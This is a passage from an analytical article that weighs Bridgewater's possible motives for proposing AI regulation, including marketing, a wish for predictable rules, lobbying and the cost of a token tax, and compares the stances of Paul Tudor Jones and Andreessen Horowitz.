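As with Aschenbrenner's fund, quarterly filings are of little use for judging whether Bridgewater would gain or lose from AI regulation. They leave out most futures contracts, which are central to how a firm like Bridgewater invests, and the holdings they do list can change quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Bridgewater cut its reported Nvidia holding by about two-thirds. If the firm published its total exposure to AI, including bets against it, alongside each policy paper, readers could see how the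 policies discussed would affect its investments.

Marketing almost certainly plays some part. On its website, Bridgewater describes itself as being "at the frontier of integrating technology with investment decision-making". It describes Jensen's September podcast as covering AI-caused disasters, the regulations needed now, and how AI is reshaping the firm's own investing. On 27 August, Bridgewater published his conversation with Bar Dea on the importance of regulation and also announced research on its own AI model, which turned plain-language questions into database queries. It said the model outperformed leading general-purpose ones at a fraction of the cost. At the traditional 2% fee, a campaign that attracted $1 billion from new clients would bring in $20 million a year before any share of the profits.

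But marketing explains the publicity better than it explains the proposals. A firm that wanted only to look clever about AI could have published forecasts without discussing taxes. Private meetings with politicians also do little to attract clients unless somebody leaks them. A better test of Bridgewater's motives would be whether it keeps working on the subject after newspapers lose interest, for instance by sending regulators long technical comments on draft rules, even though hardly any clients would read them.

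The wish for predictable rules has the most support in the July letter, where the three investment chiefs worry about uncertainty over longer horizons. Uncertainty alone can reduce an investment's value as much as a tax. A data centre that earns $1 billion a year for 15 years is worth about $8.6 billion to investors who require an 8% return. If they fear unknown rules and require 10% instead, its value falls to $7.6 billion, even though no rule has passed. A permanent 10% tax on its earnings would leave it worth $7.7 billion if investors still required 8%. They would do slightly better with the tax, provided they believed it would stay at 10%.

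Some of Bridgewater's proposals fit this explanation. The 5% threshold for computing capacity is clear, and companies could tell when they were approaching it. Other proposals fit badly, because government interviews with lab staff about new models could uncover something alarming at any time, and nobody could predict how officials would respond. Hedgeweek's account of the proposals also does not include a federal law to override state rules, the first thing many investors who want predictability ask for.

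Lobbying records might show which proposals the firm pushes hardest when it is not writing for the public. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put AI lobbying spending at a record $130 million in 2025. But the records can miss some lobbying, because federal law generally requires people to register as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client or employer lobbying over three months. A chief executive who has a few informal talks with senators may not have to register. Companies that do file must list the subjects they lobbied on and the amount they spent, but not which side they took.

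The best explanation for Bridgewater's conduct, on the evidence so far, is that it fears both AI accidents and a backlash that could hurt its AI holdings. Fear of accidents alone would not explain its support for a token tax, and fear for its holdings alone would not explain its support for slowing AI down. Its commercial interest in being an authority on AI probably also made it more willing to speak publicly.

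### "We would pay too"

Bridgewater has responded to doubts about its motives by acknowledging that the taxes and regulations it recommends would apply to it too, HedgeCo.Net reported. The token tax would, but it would probably cost the firm little. If Bridgewater bought $50 million of AI services a year, the tax would add $17.5 million. Managing $100 billion at an average fee of 1% brings in $1 billion, so the tax would take less than 2% of the firm's fee income. Rival funds would also pay it. If Bridgewater ran more of its own models, as its August research suggests it could, a tax on the price of AI services would not apply to them.

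The other rules would barely affect a hedge fund, because it controls far less than 5% of American computing capacity and the safety interviews are aimed at labs that develop the most powerful models.

Bridgewater's clients could lose far more through their shares in AI companies than the firm would pay in tax on its own AI use. If its funds had 10% of $100 billion in those companies, a 17.5% fall in the shares would cost them $1.75 billion, a hundred times the tax. If the funds were betting against the companies, they would gain instead. The reply answers a charge of hypocrisy but doesn't settle what the firm owns, which matters more.

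### The same test for other investors

Paul Tudor Jones's motives are easier to judge in some ways. He has no well-known AI fund to advertise, and he has kept up his warnings since May 2025. In September 2026 he called the arrival of the AI age ominous and compared it to waiting for a category 6 hurricane, 东方财富网 reported. Jones also asked Congress to let states keep their power to regulate AI, and he was buying AI shares in May 2026, so he has argued for rules that could cost him money. This suggests he is sincere, though less strongly than it would for an investor who could not sell, because a trader can sell his shares long before a law passes.

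A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $350,000 on lobbying and digital advertising against New York's RAISE Act, according to The American Prospect, and the firm's founders have given far more to election campaigns. This spending fits their financial interest, since venture firms gain most from rapid growth and bear little of the damage from a disaster. It also fits what Marc Andreessen has written since 2023 about the deaths that slower progress could cause. The founders clearly want to stop strict rules, but they would have reason to spend this money whether they were worried about patients waiting for cures or only about their start-ups.
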